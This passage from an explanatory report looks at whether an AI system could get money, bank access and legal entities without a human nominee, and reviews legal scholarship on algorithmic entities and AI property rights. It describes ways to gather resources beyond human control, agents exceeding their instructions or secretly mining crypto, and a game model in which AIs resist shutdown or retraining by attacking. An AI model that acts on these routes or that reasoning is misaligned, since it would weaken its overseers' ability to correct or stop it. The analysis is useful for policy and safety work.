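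Comer may not have time to press for one, because Democrats take control of the House and its subpoena power on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The committee's incoming chair, Robert Garcia, has started by telling 13 allies of President Trump to preserve their records (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*). Unless Garcia takes an interest in Delaware, the inquiry will probably lapse.

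Quinn reported on November 19, 2026, that the bill was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it. The text is written for the 2025–2026 legislature, so a sponsor would probably have to introduce it in the new one that meets in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, passing it would take three-fifths of the members of each chamber, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it or repealed it sooner.

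## Can an AI system reach banks and ordinary money without a person?

An AI system cannot lawfully turn cryptocurrency into dollars in a US bank account unless a human is named as the person behind the account. The IRS and the bank both require that name, but neither checks whether the human or software makes the daily decisions. The main alternative is to spend the cryptocurrency directly, which works fairly well for buying computing power but poorly for paying rent.

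Suppose the backup program has $20,000 in bitcoin and needs to rent a small office for $3,000 a month and pay a part-time technician $2,000 a month. The landlord and the technician both want dollars, so the program needs an account with an off-ramp, a service that turns cryptocurrency into bank money, and a bank account to receive the dollars. It cannot open either account in its own name, so suppose also that it runs a memberless LLC and that the courts accept the company.

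### A name for the tax agency

The LLC first needs an employer identification number. A new company must have one to open bank accounts and start payroll, according to *EIN Kleine Komplikation*, a note from the law firm Nossaman.

Like ClawBank's Aineko LLC, the memberless LLC would have to name a human "responsible party". Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025), this person should be able, in practice, to direct what happens to the company's money.

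No human at the memberless LLC has that power. Its registered agent forwards letters and its lawyer answers lawsuits, but neither decides what the company buys. The program decides that, but it is not a natural person. Paying someone to lend their name would break the rules, because the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* says nominees cannot apply for a number or appear on the form.

The founder could truthfully name herself while she is still the only member, then leave. But the company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days, and it would have no one new to report. The number would not lapse automatically, but the company would be breaking the rule from then on. Nossaman says the requirement is meant to prevent fraud and reduce the number of "zombie entities" that have no live person for the IRS to contact. A memberless LLC nearly fits that description, so the IRS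 seems unlikely to make an exception for it.

The application also asks for the number of members in an LLC. By default, the IRS taxes the owner of a one-member LLC directly and treats an LLC with two or more members as a partnership. An LLC with no members fits neither default. It could perhaps choose to be taxed as a corporation, because corporate tax doesn't require an owner who can be taxed, but an authorized person would have to sign the form under penalty of perjury.

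### Selling the bitcoin

With a tax number, the LLC can apply for an account at a crypto exchange. US law generally treats a business that swaps customers' crypto for dollars as a money transmitter. Such a business must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers anti-money-laundering rules, and usually needs a license from each state where it has customers. It must verify customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions. When it sends $3,000 or more to another financial firm, it must pass on details of the customer. Exchanges that hold customers' coins must also report sales to the IRS, starting with those made in 2025.

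Whoever holds the private key, an exchange will credit dollars only to an account, and it has to know whose account it is. It may also ask where the coins came from. The backup program could answer better than Qian did, because it could match each payment to a customer's invoice.

The duty to identify the people behind a company falls mainly on banks, mutual funds, securities brokers and certain futures firms. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists these firms but not money transmitters. Large exchanges such as Coinbase ask companies for their owners' names anyway. Even if an exchange did not ask, the dollars would still have to go to a bank.

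### Opening the account

Banks must follow two rules, and the first is easier for a memberless LLC to satisfy. Under the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must obtain a company's name, address and taxpayer number before it opens an account. It must then verify this information well enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. A certificate of formation can be enough to verify the company. The bank's procedures must cover the people with authority over the account only in riskier cases where it cannot verify the company by other means.

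The second rule requires the bank to identify each individual who owns at least 25% of the company, and one individual who controls it. If five people each own 20% of a company, nobody reaches the ownership threshold, and nobody would reach it in a memberless LLC either. But the bank must always identify someone who controls the company. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from a council of US bank regulators, describes this person as a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as its chief executive.

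The memberless LLC has nobody it could truthfully name, so a bank that followed the rules would have to turn it away. Delaware's proposed AIC could raise the same question, because its manager would be an AI agent. A bank would probably want the name of someone at the company that owned the AIC.

An LLC that an agent runs for a human owner can pass both tests, as companies formed through Meow have done. Once it has dollars in the bank, it faces only the ordinary demands of doing business. The landlord wants a signature on the lease, and Andon Labs had to sign for Luna. If the technician is an employee, the company must withhold tax from her pay and file returns that a person signs.

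### What the ownership rollback changed

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 also required most small companies to name the people who owned and controlled them. They reported this to FinCEN, which kept the information in a database for law enforcement. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting US companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information it held on US persons. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

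The Illinois Attorney General, who is challenging the exemption in court, claims in *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) that it covers 99.9% of businesses and that the deletion will be complete by February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026, to overturn both rules. They argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten an act of Congress. If they win, US companies may have to report again.

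The rollback removed a report that a memberless LLC could not have completed honestly. Such a company can now exist without telling the federal government who controls it, at least until it applies for a tax number. But the rollback did not change the IRS's requirement, and FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), updated in May, confirm that banks must still obtain, verify and record the identities of the people behind their company customers. The bigger change is for investigators, who will have to ask individual banks for information they could once have looked up in a single database.

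Since February 2026, FinCEN has not required banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. On November 17 it proposed writing this relief into the rule itself. A bank might therefore take longer to notice that a company's only human has left, although it must still monitor the account and update its information when the risk warrants it.

Another part of the proposal is stricter. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when they identify a company's owners. The IRS gives these numbers to people who need to pay tax but cannot get a Social Security number, and it accepts them from responsible parties. A founder with only this kind of number could therefore get a tax number for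 her company and then fail the bank's check. Comments on the proposal are due by January 19, 2027.

Each European Union member state still runs a register of the people who own or control companies. The EU's crypto rules also go further than the American ones. Since December 2024, EU exchanges have had to attach the sender's and recipient's details to crypto transfers of any size. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custody wallet, the exchange must check whether the customer controls that wallet. From July 2027, a new regulation will ban anonymous crypto accounts. Firms that cannot find a company's owner will have to identify its senior managers instead, and the regulation is written on the assumption that these managers are human.

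### Tokens that the issuer can freeze

The backup program might prefer stablecoins to bitcoin, because the value of bitcoin set aside for a month's rent can change a lot before the program sells it. But the issuer can freeze stablecoins.

A stablecoin is a smart contract that records how many tokens each address has. The contracts for Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT also each contain a list of blocked addresses, which they check before transferring tokens. On Ethereum, Circle's contract rejects a transfer if either the sender or the recipient is on the list, while Tether's rejects it if the sender is. Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address and issue new ones elsewhere, for instance to the victim of a theft.

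Neither company needs the holder's private key to do this. The contract would reject every transfer even if the program kept producing valid signatures inside its enclave, and splitting the key among several machines would not change that.

Tether uses this power much more often than Circle. AMLBot, a company that screens crypto payments, counted 7,268 addresses that Tether blocked from 2023 to 2025, holding about $3.3 billion. Circle blocked 372 addresses holding about $109 million. Part of the difference comes from policy, as Tether often acts on police requests, while Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, for example, Circle promptly froze about $75,000 in USDC at the listed addresses.

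These sums are small compared with the more than $180 billion of USDT in circulation at the end of 2025, so an honest program would probably never lose its tokens this way. But if a customer paid it with stolen money and Tether blocked its address by mistake, it would have trouble appealing without a legal person to sue on its behalf. Legal title is therefore useful even for an asset that seems to require only a key to hold.

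The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 18, 2027, makes this ability to freeze tokens a legal requirement for stablecoins meant for payments. Issuers must be technically able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law, and they must obey lawful orders to seize or destroy tokens, so a stablecoin that nobody could freeze would not qualify. Issuers must also back every token with a dollar's worth of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets, and publish the makeup of these reserves each month.

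The act also makes issuers identify their customers. Regulators are still working out the details, and NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries* lists a July 2026 proposal on customer identification for issuers, with comments due in August. But most people who hold stablecoins are not the issuer's direct customers, because they buy tokens on an exchange or receive them from someone else. Circle redeems USDC directly for businesses, not the general public, and Tether's minimum redemption is $100,000. The backup program could therefore receive and spend stablecoins without dealing with the issuer, but it would have to sell them through an exchange to get dollars.

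Bitcoin has no issuer and no list of blocked addresses. One of the computers that add payments to the record could leave out the program's transaction, but another could include it a few minutes later. To freeze the program's bitcoin, someone would need its key or a rule change that most of the network agrees to. An exchange can still refuse coins that have passed through a suspicious address, so a holder may be free to move bitcoin but have trouble selling it.

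### Whose name is on the account

Many people now let AI agents use their bank accounts. Mills (2026), in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, reports that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. The agents usually log in with a human customer's password and permission, but most banks' guidelines require humans to log in to their own accounts.

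Some of the agents have apparently gone beyond their instructions, and some have phoned call centers. The banks often cannot tell whether the customer wanted a transaction or even which agent made it. These claims come mostly from unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley told Mills that it had not seen "rogue" agents on its platforms. But it is plausible that banks struggle to tell agents from customers, since an agent with the right password looks much like its owner.

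JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, defended the restrictions on October 13 while discussing the bank's quarterly results. He argued that unrestricted access would endanger both customers and the bank (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). Mills reports that most banks allow or are moving toward read-only access, which would let an agent check a balance but not make payments.

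Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* describes how some smaller banks are opening their accounts to agents while JPMorgan restricts them. The choice of bank will therefore matter to someone who wants an agent to do their shopping. It matters less to an AI system without a nominee, because JPMorgan and the smaller banks are all deciding what an agent may do with a human customer's account. The account stays in the customer's name, and the customer can change the password.

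Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, went further in September 2026 with its Account for Agent product. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it both as an account that an agent "can hold" and as a business account that agents can use under set permissions. The second is more accurate legally. The business can step in at any time, and Ant promises to cover all losses if someone tricks the agent with a malicious prompt or the agent misreads an instruction. That promise makes sense only if the money belongs to the business, so the account is almost certainly in the business's name.

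Banks and payment companies need a legal person to hold responsible when something goes wrong. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) quotes an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, which says agents' wallets "can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do".

Even with a human customer, it can be hard to work out who should bear a loss. US law generally requires banks to refund consumers for transfers they did not authorize. But if a consumer gave another person their password, the law does not cover that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. Courts and regulators have not settled whether an AI agent counts as another person under this rule, and until they do, a cautious bank has a good reason to keep agents out.

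### Buying without dollars

The backup program can avoid all these checks if it never needs dollars. Its main cost is disk space, which it can buy with crypto. Filecoin, a blockchain network for storage, lets people rent out spare disk space for tokens, and Akash does something similar for computing. Some conventional hosting companies also accept bitcoin or stablecoins. Bayern imagined roughly this business in 2014, and much of what it would need now exists.

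Online services have also become easier for a program to buy. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a payment method named after the rarely used web error code 402, "Payment Required". Suppose the program needs a weather forecast. It requests one, and the seller's server replies with the code, a price of one cent and a payment address. The program signs a stablecoin payment, attaches it to a second request and receives the forecast. It doesn't need an account with the seller, and the seller doesn't need to know whether a human or a program paid.

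These payments were still tiny in total in March 2026. Using data from the analytics firm Artemis, CoinDesk reported about 131,000 x402 payments a day, worth about $28,000 altogether, or an average of 21 cents each. Artemis judged that roughly half of the activity was artificial, such as developers testing their software or paying themselves. If the same share of the money was artificial, genuine payments came to about $14,000 a day across the whole protocol.

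That figure is nine months old and covers only one protocol, so total payments by agents are probably much larger by now. Transaction counts are a poor measure of that total, because agents with Ant's accounts can pay each other as little as $0.000001, and a million such payments might move only one dollar. Dollar volumes that exclude artificial payments are more informative, but few reliable ones exist.

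Human labor is harder to buy. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents hire people for errands and pay them in crypto. Hundreds of thousands of people signed up, but a *Wired* reporter who looked for work there was mostly offered publicity stunts for AI startups. Freelance programmers and designers who accept stablecoins are more promising because they can do the whole job online.

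If the technician is an employee, federal law requires the LLC to pay her at least the minimum wage in cash or its equivalent, which does not include bitcoin. If she is an independent contractor, she can agree to take $2,000 a month in stablecoins. The LLC would still have to report the payments to the IRS, because they would total more than $2,000 a year, and it would need its tax number to do so.

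She would then sell the stablecoins on an exchange, in her own name, to pay for groceries. The exchange would check the technician's identity instead of the program's. The same is true of the people who rent out their disks, since they have to pay their electricity bills in dollars. An AI system can therefore get some of the benefit of an off-ramp without having one, as long as its suppliers have one and are willing to use it. The suppliers would probably charge extra, and they would have to explain to their exchange where the money came from.

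This does not solve the office problem, because most landlords want dollars and a signature. The LLC's federal taxes and state fees are also payable in dollars. The company could hire a firm that accepts crypto and pays its bills, but if that firm kept the money or closed down, the company could miss a fee and the state could dissolve it. The program would do better to give up the office and have the technician work from home.

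### Why the checks are imperfect

A bank can check that a named person exists much more easily than it can check that the person runs the company. The company tells the bank who owns and controls it, and the bank may rely on the answer unless it has reason to doubt it. The bank then checks those people's identity documents, which can all be genuine even if the company lied about who controls it. Lying to a bank can be a serious crime, which deters many people, but banks discover some lies only after the money has gone.

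Another weakness is that banks do their most thorough checks when a customer opens an account, but control of a company can change at any time afterward. Banks look for later changes partly by watching for unusual transactions. An AI system that paid the same suppliers every month might look less unusual than a human owner whose payments changed during a holiday.

The rules also assume that whoever has the power to run a company uses it. Suppose a woman owns 100% of the backup LLC, gives the bank her real name and follows the program's advice on every decision. She has told the bank the truth, since she could overrule the program at any time, and no rule requires her to form her own view of the business. Ayrey's relationship with Truth Terminal was fairly similar. The checks are reasonably good at finding a person who can answer for the money, which is what the police and tax authorities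 mostly need, but they were never designed to find out whose ideas the company follows.

This kind of imperfection does little to help an AI system avoid a nominee, because the woman who passed the bank's checks can also close the account and keep the balance.

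## Would it be good or dangerous if these routes worked?

An AI system with harmful goals would be more dangerous if it held its own money, mainly because it could buy computing power without going through a bank. The possible benefit is that an AI system with something to lose would have a reason to avoid conflict with people. But that benefit depends largely on courts enforcing the system's contracts, and holding a private key does not enable it to make them do so.

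### Companies that nobody can punish

LoPucki, who accepted Bayern's legal technique but warned against it, calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if a program makes its decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify the program.

He starts with why founders would give up both ownership and control. Some might want to finance terrorism. Others might trust software to carry out their charitable wishes more faithfully than a foundation would, or might be curious, like many people who write computer viruses. A founder might also hope to avoid liability. If she told the program only to maximize profit and it later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that she intended it.

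He then asks what a company adds. A program that encrypts people's files and demands a bitcoin ransom can collect it without a company. But it could not lease a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier who cheated it. It could pose as a human, but that would be fraud, and somebody might discover it. A company would give the program a lawful identity and let it send different people to different meetings without seeming odd.

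Bayern had already argued that memberless companies had "few systematic downsides", because a program can do nearly as much through one willing human. LoPucki answers that removing the human makes three differences. Even a very bad person usually has some limits, while a program may have no sympathy for anyone. A court can't jail a program as it could a person. And a program can copy itself and form a new company for each copy. Forming a company takes an hour in some places and costs as little as $70 in others.

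He imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning such companies. A program with a company in every one would, on average, survive in one of them. If the ten decisions were independent, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one jurisdiction did not pass the ban. Legislatures often copy each other, so the real chance would probably be lower.

The point about punishment is strongest for a program that does not need to keep its money or its machines. LoPucki says that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, but he accepts that threats might deter it from particular ways of pursuing them. Criminal law does little more with people, since the threat of prison does not stop a robber from wanting money. If the backup program could lose its servers for defrauding a customer, it would have a reason to be honest because it needs them for its business, but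 a program whose founder built it to cause harm would not have that reason.

His point about identity looks weaker because it assumes that hired agents could open the company's bank account. A memberless company would have to lie to a US bank about who controls it, so its supposedly lawful identity would also depend on fraud. A criminal program might well do better without a company.

### Would governments compete to allow them?

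Finally, LoPucki argues that governments could not stop algorithmic entities even if they wanted to. Many governments make money by registering companies. LoPucki reports that this brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. Since a company can register in one place and operate in another, a government that tightens its rules loses customers to one that does not.

He tested how closely Delaware checks filings by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose charter replaced the board with an LLC even though a Delaware corporation's directors must be human. The state accepted the charter and later a tax report that named no director. He also cites an experiment in which J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification. These results are good evidence that few people check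 the paperwork, but they do not show that a court would uphold a company with no humans if somebody challenged it.

LoPucki thinks that preventing or controlling algorithmic entities would take four changes in the law:

- Governments would regulate advanced AI programs directly, requiring certain features and verifying them.
- They would ban algorithms from controlling companies.
- They would make every company reveal its human owners.
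- They would trace international payments automatically and in real time.

He doubts this could happen in time. Algorithmic entities might also use their money to oppose the changes, because US companies have a constitutional right to spend on elections.

Bayern, by contrast, thought that legislatures could easily stop his technique. After LoPucki's article appeared, Bayern described one reaction to his work as "honest horror." He put off weighing the overall benefits and dangers, but noted that these companies would still be subject to outside regulation.

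Later events give both LoPucki and Bayern some support. LoPucki cited an estimate that a bill to make companies disclose their owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but the Treasury has since exempted US companies from it. The evidence on control by algorithms favors Bayern, since Wyoming no longer lets smart contracts alone manage a DAO LLC and four states have banned AI personhood.

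LoPucki's own survey of eight foreign jurisdictions also suggests that competition between jurisdictions has limits. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders, and five required a company's corporate owners to appoint a human to act for them. He regards most of these humans as figureheads whom an algorithm could replace at will. Still, the requirements have survived decades of competition. One permissive jurisdiction would be enough for his argument, but other places could still regulate what a company formed there did within their borders.

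### Harms that need only a wallet

An AI agent could do a lot of damage without a company. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that agents with cryptocurrency can cause new kinds of harm. In the paper's main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme that runs as a smart contract.

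They call the first kind of harm "autonomy", meaning that people may be unable to stop or reverse what the agent does. The pyramid scheme could keep taking victims' money after somebody had shut down the agent. "Anonymity" means that investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an agent rather than a human created it. Investigators would then have trouble working out how common such schemes were.

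"Automaticity" could help an agent recruit people, because a smart contract can guarantee payment once its conditions are met. Strangers can then work for the agent without trusting it or knowing what it is. Marino and Juels imagine the agent betting on the deaths of politicians and then offering a bounty for killing them. The offer might remain open after the agent was gone.

An AI agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to send someone a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in ether. Both payments were hard to reverse, but they were the agents' mistakes rather than attempts to harm anyone. In the most worrying case, Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. This is evidence that an agent may seek resources unprompted,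 but not that it could keep or spend them.

Marino and Juels want developers to treat the mere ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability because, they argue, people can easily exchange it for goods and services. That claim is about right for computing power, which a system would need to run more copies of itself, but too strong for rent and wages, which are hard to pay in crypto. Some tests of whether a model could replicate itself already check whether it can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

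Their proposed remedies fall into four groups:

- Before releasing an agent, developers would test whether it tends to create scams or hide its transactions, and whether it can learn to use a blockchain on its own.
- Engineers would build guardrails for agents, such as spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature, reversible transactions and off switches for smart contracts.
- Exchanges and wallet companies would watch known agents' accounts, and look for signs of agents elsewhere.
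- Platforms that can freeze funds would ask for proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint, when a transaction looked unusual.

Marino and Juels want the guardrails to apply only to agents, so that other crypto users will accept them, but they also argue that agents are hard to tell apart from people. A developer can put a spending limit on the wallet it gives an agent, but an agent that has escaped its developer could open an ordinary wallet with no limit. Testing before release is more promising for such agents, because the developer still controls them at that point.

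Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges can identify customers, that stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and that Ethereum's operators have undone transactions at least once. They also consider the objection that these are familiar crypto crimes, only committed by AI agents. They reply that agents can work at greater scale, make their own mistakes and develop goals that nobody gave them. This is a good reason to expect more harm, but a weaker reason to call it a new kind of harm, since human criminals have long used irreversible payments and anonymous contracts. The case for the remedies is about as strong whether or not the harm is new in kind.

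### Property as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein, who argue for giving AI systems basic private-law rights, reach almost the opposite conclusion about AI property. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. The company that owns such a system has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it to be more useful. Either would prevent the system from achieving its present goals, so it has an incentive to resist.

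They model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The numbers represent how much each side gains.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans do not attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The AIs do better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

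A legal right not to be deleted might not be enough to prevent the conflict. In the model, humans would still make the AIs work for them, but the right would in effect move some of the humans' 5,000 to the AIs. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting. The humans need to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AIs alone, which would tempt the AIs to attack. A total of 5,000 can satisfy both conditions, but no division would work if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 instead.

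Trade is different because it creates value instead of transferring it. Salib and Goldstein suppose that courts enforce contracts between humans and AIs, and that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack. An attack would also end the trading permanently. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the right to make contracts, to own property so that they can keep what they earn, and to sue people who injure them.

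Even then, peace and mutual attack are both stable outcomes. A side that expects an attack does better to attack (1,000) than to keep trading (0), so each side needs confidence that the other won't attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans would be giving up profits they could have taken, which would credibly signal that they meant to cooperate.

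The figure of 1,667 trades also depends on a trade years from now being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the value of each trade falls by a fixed fraction d, however small, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/d in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. That allows a generous discount of about 20% a year if there is one trade a day, but only about 0.7% a year if there is one a month.

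The payoffs are only illustrative, so this does not refute the argument, but it does show that the argument requires trade to be frequent, or valuable compared with what an attack could seize. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it next year would have little reason to wait for the profits from trade.

### Three doubts about the bargain

People may eventually have nothing to sell, though Salib and Goldstein argue that the economic principle of comparative advantage could prevent this. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so it is cheaper to pay an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. But the argument fails if the system is short of something people need to live, such as energy, because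 it would then have an incentive to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein consider both shortages plausible.

Property could also make AI systems strong enough to win a war, since they could spend their earnings on weapons, political influence or research to improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model war is almost certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. They admit that a delayed war might be harder for humans to win. To address this, they propose attaching duties to the rights, such as requiring an AI to disclose how it uses its computing power and not to improve itself without human oversight. They would also withhold any right to privacy or to make copies. These terms are reasonable if conflict is the default outcome. If people could control such systems in other ways, giving them property would add risk for a smaller benefit.

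It might also be hard to withdraw the rights later. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to do so if AI systems tried to seize power and failed. That depends on people getting such a warning and surviving it. It also creates a tension in the argument, because the easier it is for humans to take the rights back, the less reason AIs have to rely on those rights.

### If AI systems do not need to ask

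All of this assumes that humans decide whether AI systems get property. Suppose instead that the backup program already controls bitcoin through a key that nobody else can use, but has no right to enforce a contract. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a storage seller who takes the payment and delivers nothing gets 5, while the program gets 0. Both sides can predict this, so they do not trade, and each gets 1.

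A smart contract can partly replace a court by releasing payment once a computer confirms that the seller is storing a file. Marino and Juels call this mechanism automaticity and fear it. A smart contract could not easily verify that a technician had done a careful repair. Self-custody would therefore allow some of the peaceful trade that Salib and Goldstein hope for, mostly in digital services.

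A memberless company would go further. If Bayern is right, AI systems can already have most of the proposed rights through one. But an AI system would learn little from these rights about whether humans meant to cooperate, because they would come from a gap in the law that a state could close. A developer such as Anthropic could also still retrain or delete a model it owned, and that power is the main cause of conflict in the game.

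Humans would lose some of their bargaining power as well. The duties that Salib and Goldstein propose work only if humans can take something away from an AI that breaches them, and a court could not collect bitcoin that only the backup program could move. The program would also have much of the privacy that Salib and Goldstein would deny it, and money to run more copies of itself. Humans would still control the courts, the banks and most of the data centers, but how much power that gave them would depend on what the program was trying to buy.

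### When a nominee is still worth the fee

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI system has $100,000 and can leave it with a nominee who charges 5% and has a 10% chance of stealing everything. On average, the system keeps 90% of $95,000, or $85,500. The nominee can spend this money anywhere.

Suppose the system holds its own key and has a 4% chance of losing the money, for instance because a chip fails. It keeps $96,000 on average. But some sellers will refuse its bitcoin and others will charge extra. If these restrictions reduce the value of the money by about 11%, the system is back to $85,500, so self-custody is better only if they reduce it by less.

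The backup program buys mostly disk space, which it can pay for in crypto. If the restrictions cost it 2%, it keeps about $94,100 and should hold its own key. An AI system that ran a shop like Andon Market would need a lease, staff and ordinary suppliers. If the restrictions cost it 30%, it would keep only $67,200, so it would do better with a nominee, even one with a 10% chance of being a thief.

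The choice of nominee matters a lot. If the risk of theft were just 2%, self-custody would be better only if the restrictions cost less than about 3%. The averages don't distinguish between losing a little and losing everything, but the system could reduce the risk of losing everything by dividing the money among several nominees.

Human bargaining power therefore depends on access to the ordinary economy as well as on who holds the key. If exchanges became stricter and the cost of the restrictions rose from 8% to 15%, the system in the example would switch from self-custody to a nominee, even though its key was as safe as before. If landlords and employees began to accept stablecoins, the cost would fall and human nominees would lose business.

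A government could offer AI systems bank accounts and enforceable contracts in return for accepting duties, which resembles the case for Delaware's bill. The offer would be valuable to a system running a shop, but worth much less to one that needed only computing power, which it could already buy with crypto. To have leverage over that second system, governments would probably have to require sellers of computing power to identify their customers, which would be hard to enforce on decentralized markets such as Akash.
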